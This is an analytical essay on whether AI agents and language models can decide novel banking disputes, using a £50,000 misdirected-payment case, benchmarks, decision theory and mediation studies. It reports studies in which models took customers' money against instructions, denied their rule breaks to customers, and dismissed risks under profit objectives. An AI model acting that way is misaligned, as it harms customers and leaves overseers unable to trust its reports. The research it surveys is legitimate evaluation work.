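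More seriously, the method assumes that each new dispute is an independent draw from the same mixture of types as past disputes, so its estimate is too low after a shock. A bank's disputes from 2019 would have included almost none about holidays that governments had made illegal to take, so such disputes added almost nothing to *N*₁. In the spring of 2020 they arrived in large numbers. Payments by customers' AI agents might cause a similar surge in disputes at a bank whose records end before people had such agents. It is safer to treat the 0.15% as the share of disputes that will be of a new type in a quiet year.

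### The argument from financial crises

The best-known argument that AI is weakest where precedents are missing concerns financial crises. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) compares two jobs of financial authorities. Day-to-day supervision of individual firms gives AI plenty of data, clear objectives and repeated decisions. Preventing a collapse of the whole system involves rare events, each different from the last.

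Financial crises have some weaknesses in common. Firms borrow heavily, rush into the assets that are easiest to sell when trouble starts, and can't see clearly enough into one another's affairs to trust each other. But these weaknesses are too general to show where the next crisis will begin, and authorities usually learn only afterwards which data would have been useful. The worst crises therefore involve what the economist Frank Knight in 1921 called uncertainty, where nobody can put sensible probabilities on what may happen. Even a supervisor with a probability for every threat would have to choose when to raise the alarm, accepting either more false alarms or more missed crises.

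World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* also argues that AI needs far more data to learn from than people do, and that it needs fixed objectives. It adds that AI has difficulty with strategic interactions, where the best action depends on how others will respond.

During the nickel crisis, the LME had no recent records of how several simultaneous defaults would affect the price. Its objective also changed, because collecting collateral, which usually protects the clearing house, had become the danger.

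People also do badly in crises, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves treat it as almost a truism that crises surprise the authorities. The rarity of crises is therefore a reason to doubt both human and automated decisions. It favours people only if they have something the software lacks, such as knowledge from other fields or the ability to change the objective.

Crises may also be more predictable than the argument implies. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, studied 42 countries since 1950 and found that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, the chance of a crisis beginning within the next three was about 40%. A simple statistical model can detect that combination, but it can't predict which firm will fail or determine what to do on the morning of a crisis, which were the questions NSCC and the LME faced.

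Sample Space's *News, Views and Research* (2023), commenting on the paper, noted that simpler models that people can interpret may do better than AI when there are few examples. On that view, the difficulty comes partly from using methods that need a lot of data, and a bank could reduce it by choosing a different method.

AI may also change how often such events happen. The 2023 paper argued that AI both helps find unknown dangers and creates new ones, and that its overall effect depends on which is stronger. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argued that AI could either worsen a crisis or calm it, depending on the objectives people give it, how severe the shock is and how market participants react to each other. But they expected future crises to be more intense, because AI reacts so quickly.

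The argument is convincing about systems that learn from records of past events. It is less convincing that people would do better, because it offers little direct evidence of how they perform in the same situations. It also applies only partly to a disputes department, where most of the work resembles jobs with plenty of past data. A bank can therefore have excellent results overall while its system fails on the few cases without precedent.

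### Do language models escape the problem?

Much of this reasoning assumes that a system learns from a table of past cases. A language model also learns from text, including contracts, court judgments and histories of past crises, and it can use a policy written this morning. Given the facts of the £50,000 payment, it could identify that neither "authorised" nor "unauthorised" fits and set out what each party might fairly claim. Neither a rule engine nor a fraud score can do that. Language models therefore avoid the simplest form of the problem, because they can produce a relevant response to a case that appears in no records. Those responses still need to be tested for reliability.

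The most useful public test so far is τ-Banking, a simulated customer service department at an invented bank. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built it in *τ-Knowledge* to find out whether AI agents can follow company policies they have never seen. The bank has 698 documents covering its products, internal procedures and software tools. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has to search the documents, work out which policies apply and call the right tools, some of which it can discover only in the documents. The 97 tasks require, on average, about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls each. An agent passes a task if the bank's database ends up in exactly the state specified for that task.

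In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's policy and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. In another, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

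The best agent in early 2026, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. No agent that had to do its own searching succeeded on all four attempts at more than 13.4% of the tasks. Without the documents, the models completed about 2% of the tasks on average, which confirms that they weren't relying on memory.

Search was only part of the difficulty. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents each task required, the best result, from Claude Opus 4.5, was only 39.7%. They sorted the failures by cause with the help of a language model, and about 23% involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. A customer might ask which account had the best referral bonus, for example, and the agent would assume the customer meant credit cards. In about 4% of failures, the agent believed the customer too readily. For example, agents paid out because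 the customer said a dispute had been approved, after the bank's system had reported that it was still under review.

Scores have improved quickly since then. In May 2026 Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a report from the company that developed the test, put GPT-5.5 at 37.4%, and at 20.6% for success in all four attempts. The highest scores are now in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, from a firm that runs tests on models independently:

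| Reported by | Best agent | Conditions | Tasks completed at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Searches for documents | 25.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Receives the key documents | 39.7% |
| Sierra, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Searches, with a choice of tools | 37.4% |
| Artificial Analysis, 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis' own run | 51.3% |

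Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored less than a percentage point below Qwen3.8 Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026 according to Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max*. The rows aren't strictly comparable. Pinecone, which sells search software for AI agents, cites a leaderboard score of 46.4% for GPT-5.5. That is nine points above Sierra's figure for the same model, so the set-up or test version evidently makes a large difference.

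The test's results may also be missing the strongest models of autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September, in the same update that ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 joint first. It replaced the test with a broader set of 657 office workflows, some in finance, whose tasks developers can't see in advance. GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a restriction 41.6% of the time on this set. Although the two tests differ, this result suggests that the newest models still often fail at long tasks governed by unfamiliar rules.

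A bank's agent may perform worse if a model builds it than if the bank's engineers do. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build three agents each for the same banking tasks, and counted only the worst of the three results on each task. Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored 24.3%, and no other combination of model and software exceeded 4%.

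Agents can improve by keeping notes on earlier cases. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent four attempts at each banking task and a memory for storing lessons. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions. With Claude Sonnet 5, average success rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. All three researchers work for the company that sells the memory system, and the gain comes from repeating the same tasks. Even so, the result shows that an agent that has seen the right answer often gets the next identical case right. In a novel conflict, nobody can supply the correct sequence of actions after the first attempt, because nobody knows what it is.

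The same limitation applies to τ-Banking as a whole. Its policies are unfamiliar to the agents, but every task has a right answer. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks confirmed each expected result, which they could hardly have done if the policies didn't settle who should get the money. Only two of the 97 tasks come close to testing a gap in the rules, by checking that an agent doesn't invent information missing from the documents. *Bank-World* (2026), a newer banking benchmark, goes further by checking for cases where the total balance is right but the agent has paid recipients the wrong shares or ignored a required approval. But its grading also depends on knowing beforehand what each recipient is entitled to.

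An agent could therefore get full marks on τ-Banking and still handle the £50,000 payment badly, while an agent that fails a task because it missed one document out of 19 might reason sensibly about who should bear a loss. The scores are more relevant to the earlier step of establishing that no rule covers a case and that it may need to go to a person. To do this, an agent first has to find and understand every rule that might apply. According to the published scores, even the best agents fail about half of the tasks that depend on this kind of reading.

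## Can a system choose between two bad outcomes?

Suppose a bank's AI agent has read every relevant document and correctly concluded that no rule covers the £50,000 payment. The firm still has £20,000 of the money, and somebody has to decide this afternoon what happens to it. Software can easily pick the option with the lowest expected loss if it knows the size and probability of each possible loss, but in a novel conflict it knows neither.

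### Freeze or release?

The bank can freeze the £20,000 while it investigates, or leave it with the firm. If the bank leaves it, the firm may spend or move the money before anyone settles who should have it, and the customer won't get it back. Let *q* be the chance of that. If the bank freezes money that the firm would have kept available anyway, it hurts an honest business for nothing. The firm might pay its rent late, for example, or lose a supplier. Let *L* be the cost of that harm in pounds.

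| | The money would have disappeared (chance *q*) | The money would have stayed (chance 1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | £0 | *L* |
| Release | £20,000 | £0 |

To get the expected loss of an option, the bank multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Freezing comes to (1 − *q*)*L* and releasing to 20,000*q*, so freezing has the lower expected loss when

$$q > \frac{L}{L + 20{,}000}$$

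Suppose the bank's fraud team puts *q* at 0.3. Releasing the money then has an expected loss of £6,000, and the decision depends on *L*:

| Harm of freezing an honest firm (*L*) | Freeze if *q* exceeds | Expected loss from freezing | Decision at *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0.20 | £3,500 | Freeze |
| £15,000 | 0.43 | £10,500 | Release |
| £20,000 | 0.50 | £14,000 | Release |

The decision switches when *L* is about £8,600. The bank would have to know the firm's affairs very well to tell whether a freeze would cost the firm £8,000 or £9,000.

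One of the zeros in the first table is also debatable, because it assumes that a freeze costs the firm nothing if the money would otherwise have disappeared. An honest firm might have spent the money on next month's wages, so the freeze would hurt it too. If the bank counts that harm, freezing costs *L* in both columns, and the bank should freeze only if *q* exceeds *L*/20,000. At *L* = £7,000, this raises the threshold from 0.26 to 0.35, so if *q* is 0.3 the bank would release the money instead of freezing it. Whether to count the harm depends on whether the firm has any right to pay its staff with money it received by mistake, which is part of the dispute.

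### Deciding without a probability

A bank that doesn't trust its estimate of *q* can use minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. The bank works out the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option where that figure is smallest.

At *L* = £15,000, releasing the money could lead to a regret of £20,000, while freezing it could lead to at most £15,000. The bank would therefore freeze the money under minimax regret but release it under expected loss.

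The rules disagree because minimax regret does not use *q*. The bank would freeze even if *q* were 1%, when releasing has an expected loss of £200 and freezing has one of £14,850. Freezing would be foolish if the 1% came from thousands of similar cases. But if the 0.3 is a guess someone on the fraud team made to complete a form, the expected loss of £6,000 is a guess too. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how far the bank should trust *q*, which neither rule can determine.

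Minimax regret doesn't fully avoid probabilities either. In this example, it always gives the same answer as expected loss with *q* set at 0.5. It can also give strange results when the bank has more options. Suppose the firm proposes a business deal that would earn £8,000 if the money stays safe but lose £25,000 if it doesn't. The missed profit raises the worst regret from freezing to £23,000. The worst regret from releasing is still £20,000, and the deal's is £25,000. Adding the deal therefore changes the bank's choice from freezing the money to releasing it, even though the bank rejects the deal.

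### Where would the numbers come from?

*q* is hard to estimate for the reason Knight described, since no record exists of what firms do with money that a stranger's AI agent sent them by mistake. Sometimes the bank can decide without a precise estimate. If everyone at the bank agrees that *q* is between 0.3 and 0.6 and *L* is £5,000, freezing has the lower expected loss across the whole range. At *L* = £15,000, the threshold of 0.43 falls inside the range, so the bank needs a better estimate. It may eventually get one, because each such case adds to its records.

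More records would help less with *L*. The bank could use them to estimate what a week without £20,000 usually costs a small firm, but the calculation also treats a pound lost by the firm as being as bad as a pound lost by a customer who may lose her house. If the bank counted each of her pounds as 1.75 of the firm's, the two options would tie at *q* = 0.3 and *L* = £15,000, and with any higher weight the bank would freeze. It is hard to imagine a measurement that would establish whether 1.75 is correct.

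*Human in the Loop!*, by the philosopher Ruth Chang, argues that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls choosing between such options a hard choice, such as whether to become a physician or an architect. Philosophers often test for parity by slightly improving one option. If freezing and releasing were exactly equal, reducing the harm freezing does to the firm by £50 should make freezing clearly right. If the bank's staff are just as torn as before, the options were probably not equal.

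An ordinary scoring program cannot represent a case where neither option is better and the two are not equal. It gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Chang objected in the New Statesman (2021) that AI treats values like lengths or weights, and that "there is no meterstick of human values". A sceptic could reply that one option is better but the bank can't tell which. Even then, the bank would be in much the same position in practice, since it has no way to find out.

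According to *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, many designers deal with conflicting values by assigning a weight to each criterion, looking at a sample of results and adjusting the weights until the results seem acceptable. This works if people can recognise an acceptable result. They may well do so for routine card refunds, but in a novel conflict they disagree about which results are acceptable.

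Chang's alternative is a machine that recognises a hard choice and stops for human input. She thinks that in cases of uncertainty, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin. In a hard choice, she thinks the options do rule it out, so a program that breaks ties by returning the first option on its list would be making a mistake. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that some hard choices can be settled arbitrarily and that keeping a person involved will often defeat the purpose of automation. The second objection is serious for a bank. Software could score the harm to each party separately and stop whenever neither option is better for everyone, but it would then stop on almost every dispute the bank handles, including the £80 coat.

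Chang's standard examples also concern people choosing a life for themselves, whereas the bank is choosing for a customer and a firm who may both reject its reasons. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends her idea to groups of people with different interests, and draws attention to who has power over how the choice is resolved. Even if an economist could produce a defensible figure for *L*, the firm could still ask why the bank gets to use it, especially as the customer may bring a claim against the bank if the money disappears. The customer and the firm could settle the figure themselves if they can reach a bargain (see Can a system find a compromise between the parties?).

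The courts decided the LME cases largely by asking whether Chamberlain had the power to weigh Elliott's profits against the risk of defaults, not whether he had struck the best balance.

Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* concludes that whether to delegate a decision to AI depends on how the choice and the values in it are structured, not on how much is at stake. On that view, a bank could reasonably let software calculate a $500 million margin call under a settled formula, but not let it decide alone who should be £20,000 short on Friday. The stakes still affect how carefully someone should check the result.

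### People make these trade-offs too

People also weigh harms to different parties against each other, and they rarely explain how. When DTCC's staff waived Robinhood's charge, they weighed the danger of several brokers failing against the extra risk to NSCC's other members, with no written test for comparing the two. An employee may freeze one firm's money and release another's a few days later without any reason for the difference.

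A formula has an advantage over a decision two lawyers reach by phone, because anyone who can see the formula can work out what it assumes. Suppose a bank holds payments when its fraud score exceeds 0.9. If the score is an accurate probability, that threshold minimises expected loss only if holding an honest payment does nine times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one through. Even if the bank never considered this ratio, an auditor can calculate it and the board can discuss whether it is sensible.

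The formula will also use the same *L* on Monday and Thursday, which is fairer to the two firms if their situations are alike. But if the bank has set *L* too low, every firm suffers from the same error, whereas inconsistent employees would have got some cases right. A published weight is therefore most useful when someone outside the team that chose it can get it changed.

### How language models weigh conflicting values

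A language model has no *L* that an auditor can look up. Its developers train it on text and on examples of preferred answers, and researchers have to infer its priorities from its choices.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to put one value ahead of another, and found that models from different developers had systematically different priorities. Developers' written specifications for good behaviour also contradicted themselves in places. Where the models disagreed most, they broke those specifications 5 to 13 times as often. A bank that changes its model supplier may therefore change how it treats customers without anyone having decided to.

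*Are We Aligned?* (2025) is more reassuring. The models it tested ranked values in much the same order as both a representative US sample and people who work in AI. They consistently put safety ahead of autonomy, for instance. But agreement about which value usually comes first is of limited help with the £50,000 payment, because people who share values could still disagree about the house and the wages. When fairness conflicted with privacy, the Gemini Flash models and Microsoft's phi-4 expressed no clear preference more than half the time, which might be the right response to a hard choice or just a failure to answer.

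The instructions a firm gives a model can also change what it recommends. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models act as a financial operations assistant at an invented manufacturer. Each model read an internal document with an ambiguous warning, such as accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, along with a manager's reassurance. With no stated objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of 1,200 trials. When So added a paragraph that made profitability the main objective and warned against both needless escalation and missed risks, they did so in 60.5% of another 1,200 trials.

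In So's follow-up experiment, the instructions no longer included the warning about escalation. A profit objective alone still increased by 8.3 percentage points the share of responses that dismissed the risk, and an instruction to use sound business judgment increased it by 7.2. A safety objective alone made almost no difference. A bank could easily write "sound business judgment" into an agent's instructions without realising that this might affect which cases reach its staff.

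The models varied a great deal. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed the risk over 15 points more often with the profit paragraph, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. All eight models date from 2025, and the documents in the main experiment concerned accidents and chemical labels. The effect also appeared in five other industries, including investment management, but none of these tests required a model to choose between two people with claims to the same money.

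*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) put 1,440 questions to each of ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, based on conflicts such as security against personal freedom. When a model was asked to play someone on one side of a conflict, its answers moved towards that side for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. This mostly confirms that models follow instructions. But if a bank has the same agent present a customer's case and then decide it, the first task might influence the second.

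Urgency had a more surprising effect. When Zhang and colleagues demanded an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, all ten models gave security a higher priority than in the same conflicts without pressure. If that carried over to payments, an agent might be quicker to freeze the firm's money simply because the customer had a Friday deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used isolated two-sided conflicts and that a language model scored all the answers, though they checked its scores against those of human judges.

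### Does the answer survive rewording?

If *L* is a fact about the harm to a firm, it shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked models to reason within one school of ethics at a time, such as utilitarianism, and gave them three versions of each scenario. They translated the answers into formal logic, partly using another model, and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school.

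The 78% figure probably overstates the problem for a bank choosing a model in late 2026. Nokhiz and colleagues tested three fairly small open models and compared only three pairs of answers for each scenario. Some of the rewordings also shifted the moral emphasis slightly, so a careful person might have answered them differently too.

Other features of a conversation can matter. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments changed with the language of the scenario, and *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that models' value preferences were inconsistent across responses of different lengths. Customers write in many languages and at different lengths, so a bank would want to check for both problems.

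Models can also leave out a consideration. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models acting as investment advisers relied mainly on how much risk the client claimed to be comfortable with, and largely neglected how much the client could afford. Letting the models search the web helped only partly. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reproduces a response in which GPT-4o, running an imaginary company, decided whether to exploit its users' private data. It calculated that exploiting the data would earn the company 66 units instead of 44 if its competitor didn't do the same, and it chose to exploit the data. Privacy had no number in the calculation, so it had no effect on the result. This is a single response from an old model, but a person filling in the freeze-or-release table could make the same mistake by leaving out the wages.

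### Clear rules and real disputes

Clear rules seem to protect a model's decisions from customer pressure and assigned objectives, but a novel conflict has no such rules. For *The Harness Is the Model*, Mehmet Murat Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank with conduct rules based on EU law and ran four open-weight models through 156 cases. They handled between 87% and 92% of cases correctly, depending on the software around the model. When an impatient customer threatened to leave and the instructions mentioned satisfaction targets, violations rose only from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, So reports that models escalated unambiguous violations regardless of their objective.

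AI models have sometimes broken even clear rules. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) had twelve models play the head of a trading firm that could repay a loan only by taking its customers' money, which the instructions didn't allow. In the basic version, OpenAI's o1-preview took the money in 10% of runs and GPT-4o took it in nearly all. These models are now old. The case also didn't involve competing legitimate claims, because the firm had no right to the money.

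Huyut also found that when the agents broke a rule, they denied it to the customer 26% of the time, although this figure comes from an exploratory part of the study. In those cases, an auditor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. To learn how an agent weighs the parties' interests, the bank has to check where the money went.

Experimental dilemmas are also tidier than real disputes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes how to build them from novels and other older books. For each candidate, a logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. The freeze-or-release choice would fail this kind of check if the bank could freeze half the money instead. A bank employee could also phone the firm and ask what it planned to do with the £20,000, which might improve the estimate of *q* more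 than reasoning about values would.

A bank could still learn from testing its own agent on the £50,000 payment. It could describe the case in the customer's words and then in the firm's, vary the harm to the firm, and record the value of *L* at which the agent switches from freezing to releasing. If the agent switches at £3,000 in one version and £12,000 in the other, the bank has good reason not to let it decide. If it switches at £8,600 every time, it is consistent, but someone with the authority to decide must still judge whether £8,600 is the right threshold.

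## Can a system find a compromise between the parties?

The bank can freeze or release the £20,000 without asking anyone, but a compromise needs the customer and the firm to agree. Current language models can suggest sensible trade-offs when somebody tells them what each side wants. There is little evidence so far that their suggestions lead more people to settle. The best-known AI system for deciding private disputes can't issue a decision until a person signs it.

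### What a compromise requires

The bank first has to learn what people need, which may differ from what they demand. The customer demands her £50,000 back, but she needs £50,000 on Friday and may not care who supplies it. The firm demands to keep the £30,000 it has spent, but it may only need to avoid repaying the money all at once.

Somebody then has to think of terms that meet those needs. The bank's software offers the codes "authorised" and "unauthorised", and neither includes a loan or a payment plan. Some existing systems allow limited compromise. On Visa's collaboration path, for example, the acquirer can accept part of a claim but can't propose terms the form has no field for.

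Whoever makes the offer needs the authority to bind the bank. An employee who handles disputes may be able to refund £500 but not to lend £30,000, which is usually up to the credit department. If the firm uses another bank, that bank would have to cooperate. The bank also can't simply tell the customer what it knows about the firm's finances, because that information is confidential.

Finally, the parties have to accept the compromise. If the firm refuses and the bank takes the money anyway, the bank is again imposing a decision.

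### A settlement range for the £30,000

Suppose the firm agrees to return the £20,000 it still has. The customer asks her bank to make up the other £30,000, and the bank refuses.

A claimant seeking £30,000 from a bank thinks she has a 60% chance of winning in court and expects to spend £3,000 on the case. Her claim is therefore worth 0.6 × £30,000 − £3,000, or £15,000, to her. The bank thinks it has a 50% chance of losing and expects to spend £6,000, so it expects the case to cost 0.5 × £30,000 + £6,000, or £21,000. Any payment between £15,000 and £21,000 leaves both better off than they expect to be in court. A payment of £18,000 would leave each better off by £3,000.

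Economists have used versions of this calculation since the early 1970s. If *V* is the amount in dispute, *p*₁ is the customer's estimate of her chance of winning, *p*₂ is the bank's estimate of the same chance, and *C* is their combined costs, a payment that suits both exists when

$$(p_1 - p_2)\,V \le C$$

Settling would save the two sides £9,000 in combined costs. Their disagreement about the odds offsets £3,000 of that, which leaves a £6,000 range of payments that both would accept. If the customer put her chance at 85%, her claim would be worth £22,500 to her and no payment would suit both. With these costs, there is no such range once her estimate is more than 30 percentage points above the bank's.

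In these figures, each side pays its own costs. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs too. If the loser paid all of them, the range would be £14,400 to £19,500.

Software can easily find a payment within the range both sides would accept if they reveal their limits. Online services have offered "blind bidding" since the late 1990s, in which each side secretly enters a figure and the software splits the difference if the figures overlap. If a customer would accept as little as £15,000 and the bank would pay up to £21,000, honest entries would produce a settlement of £18,000. But if the customer enters £20,000 to get more and the bank enters £16,000 to pay less, the software will report that no deal is possible, even though both would have accepted £18,000.

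When each side knows only the worst terms it would accept itself, and neither can be sure that a deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every deal that would benefit both without outside money. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. Better software might find more of these deals, but it would still miss some.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 60% and 50% figures are guesses, because no court has decided a case like this one. They also depend on who would hear the case, since an ombudsman would ask what is "fair and reasonable" (see When can a customer insist on a human decision?).

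Some software is now meant to help with such guesses. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026), a US nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, launched a "Resolution Simulator" that gives one party a simulated decision in a commercial or construction dispute, based on that party's submissions. If the customer and the bank each ran such a tool on their own account of the facts, both might become more confident, and the range could shrink or disappear.

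The calculation also leaves out the firm. In English law, an honest recipient who has spent a mistaken payment can usually avoid repaying it only if they would not have spent that money otherwise. The employees had already earned their wages, so the firm presumably had to pay them even without the customer's £50,000. If so, the firm may still have to repay the £30,000, and the customer and the bank may be bargaining over a loss that neither will have to bear.

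Time may matter more to the customer than the amount. A payment of £21,000 next spring won't save a house purchase on Friday, so she might accept less than £15,000 if the bank paid at once. But because the bank's software is designed to keep payouts low, she has a reason to hide her deadline, which the bank needs to know to design a useful deal.

The formula also omits some of the bank's interests. If the bank loses in court, other customers with faulty AI agents can rely on the judgment, so the bank might pay more than £21,000 to avoid a ruling. A private settlement would leave no public precedent, so another bank would find the next such dispute just as novel.

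### Adding a loan and instalments

A better deal might treat the £30,000 mainly as a problem of timing. The firm returns the unspent £20,000 at once, and the bank gives the customer an interest-free loan for the other £30,000, so she has the full £50,000 on Friday. The firm then repays the loan for her at £1,250 a month over two years. At a rate of 6%, the bank gives up about £1,900 in interest.

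The firm might stop paying, so the parties also have to agree who bears the shortfall. Suppose the bank takes 60% of it and the customer 40%:

| What the firm repays | Bank's loss, excluding interest | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The full £30,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £15,000 | £9,000 | £6,000 |
| Nothing | £18,000 | £12,000 |

In the worst case, the bank has in effect paid the customer £18,000, the middle of the earlier range. Even with a one-in-three chance that the firm repays nothing, and a two-in-three chance that it repays everything, the bank's expected cost would be roughly £8,000, compared with £21,000 in court. The customer's expected loss would be £4,000 instead of £15,000, and she could still buy the house.

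The deal could fail for reasons the arithmetic doesn't cover. The customer's mortgage lender might object to her taking on a new loan the day before the purchase. The firm might refuse if its lawyers think it can keep the £30,000, or it might agree only to a smaller total. Someone would have to check with the lender and the firm in time, and get the credit department to approve the loan by Friday.

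### Language models as mediators

A mediator helps people reach their own agreement and can't impose one. For *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play the seller in an argument over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies.

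Before starting, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show what mattered most, and could earn up to $3 extra for achieving it. Hale and Gratch assigned some disputes to an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some to one of 50 people without mediation training, and left the rest without a mediator:

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |
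| None | 59 | 54.2% |

The AI mediator did best, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The mediators' messages differed much more. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute it proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews. A human mediator told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises".

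Another AI suggestion included a 20% store credit, which was not among the issues the parties had been given. This is the closest example in the experiment of a model inventing terms, although the experiment's scoring system could not value a store credit.

When buyer and seller cared about different issues, disputes mediated by the AI tended to produce more total value than those mediated by humans, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI stepped in. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear.

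A bank would have a harder job than these mediators. Hale and Gratch told the mediators each side's priorities, which spared them most of the work of finding out what people need. The mediators were also neutral, while the bank in the £50,000 case is a party to the dispute, so the customer would have good reason to be careful about what she tells its software.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how well a current model negotiates for itself. GPT-4o is old, and about half of its disputes with sellers ended without a deal, compared with about one in five when people played both roles in the original version of the scenario. The AI buyer may have been harder to settle with, since Hale and Gratch used it partly to create disputes that needed a mediator.

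In earlier studies that Hale and Gratch cite, outside raters preferred mediation messages written by a language model to those written by untrained people, but the raters had nothing at stake. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses language models for both the disputants and the mediator, allows at most five rounds of bargaining in its standard set-up, and recruits legal experts for the human evaluation. Simulations like this could be an inexpensive way to compare mediation strategies. They can't show whether a real customer would accept a settlement, because simulated customers don't face real consequences such as losing a home.

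Hale and Gratch say that anyone planning to use AI in high-stakes professional disputes would need to compare it with trained mediators, who would be a more demanding benchmark than people recruited online.

### Do models bend rules as judges do?

Finding a compromise sometimes means relaxing a rule that would be too harsh on one side. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it.

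Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, but none worked.

Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. AI models and human judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a complicated case. The models applied the rules correctly every time, whereas the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

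Posner thinks the models' consistency may also be a weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. He suggested that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which may leave out what actually influenced the judge's decision.

A bank might reasonably prefer the model's behaviour here. If two customers have the same claim, the more likeable one shouldn't get more money. The judges were also ruling on an appeal, not looking for a compromise.

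Both experiments gave the models rules or precedents to follow, but no rule or precedent settles the case of the £50,000 payment. Without clear rules, models may be much less consistent. In the experiments described in the previous section, a profit objective or a demand for an immediate answer changed their choices. The results of the two rule-based experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models will apply a settled rule than that they can't propose an exception when asked.

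For close calls, Posner still wants a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### The AI arbitrator

An arbitrator decides a dispute, and the decision, called an award, usually binds the parties. The Association that launched the simulator also runs an "AI Arbitrator", which it opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and that it accepts only low-value cases without complex factual or legal issues.

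The parties upload their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft and must sign the final award.

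The rules would be poorly suited to the £50,000 dispute. The Association can remove a case that involves more than two parties, and this one involves a customer, a firm and a bank. If an issue arises that the rules don't address, the Association or the human arbitrator decides what to do. The parties can pause the case for 30 days to try mediation, so any bargaining takes place outside the AI's procedure. They never see the draft award, so they can't use it as a starting point for a settlement.

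The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the tool is not yet suited to complex or subjective cases. It claims that early testing showed decisions 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. These figures don't measure the quality of the awards, and there was little real use to check them against. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

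The human arbitrator's signature is meant to reassure the parties, but its value depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads the draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticized the Association for publishing no firm guidance on how thorough the review should be.

### Unable, or not allowed?

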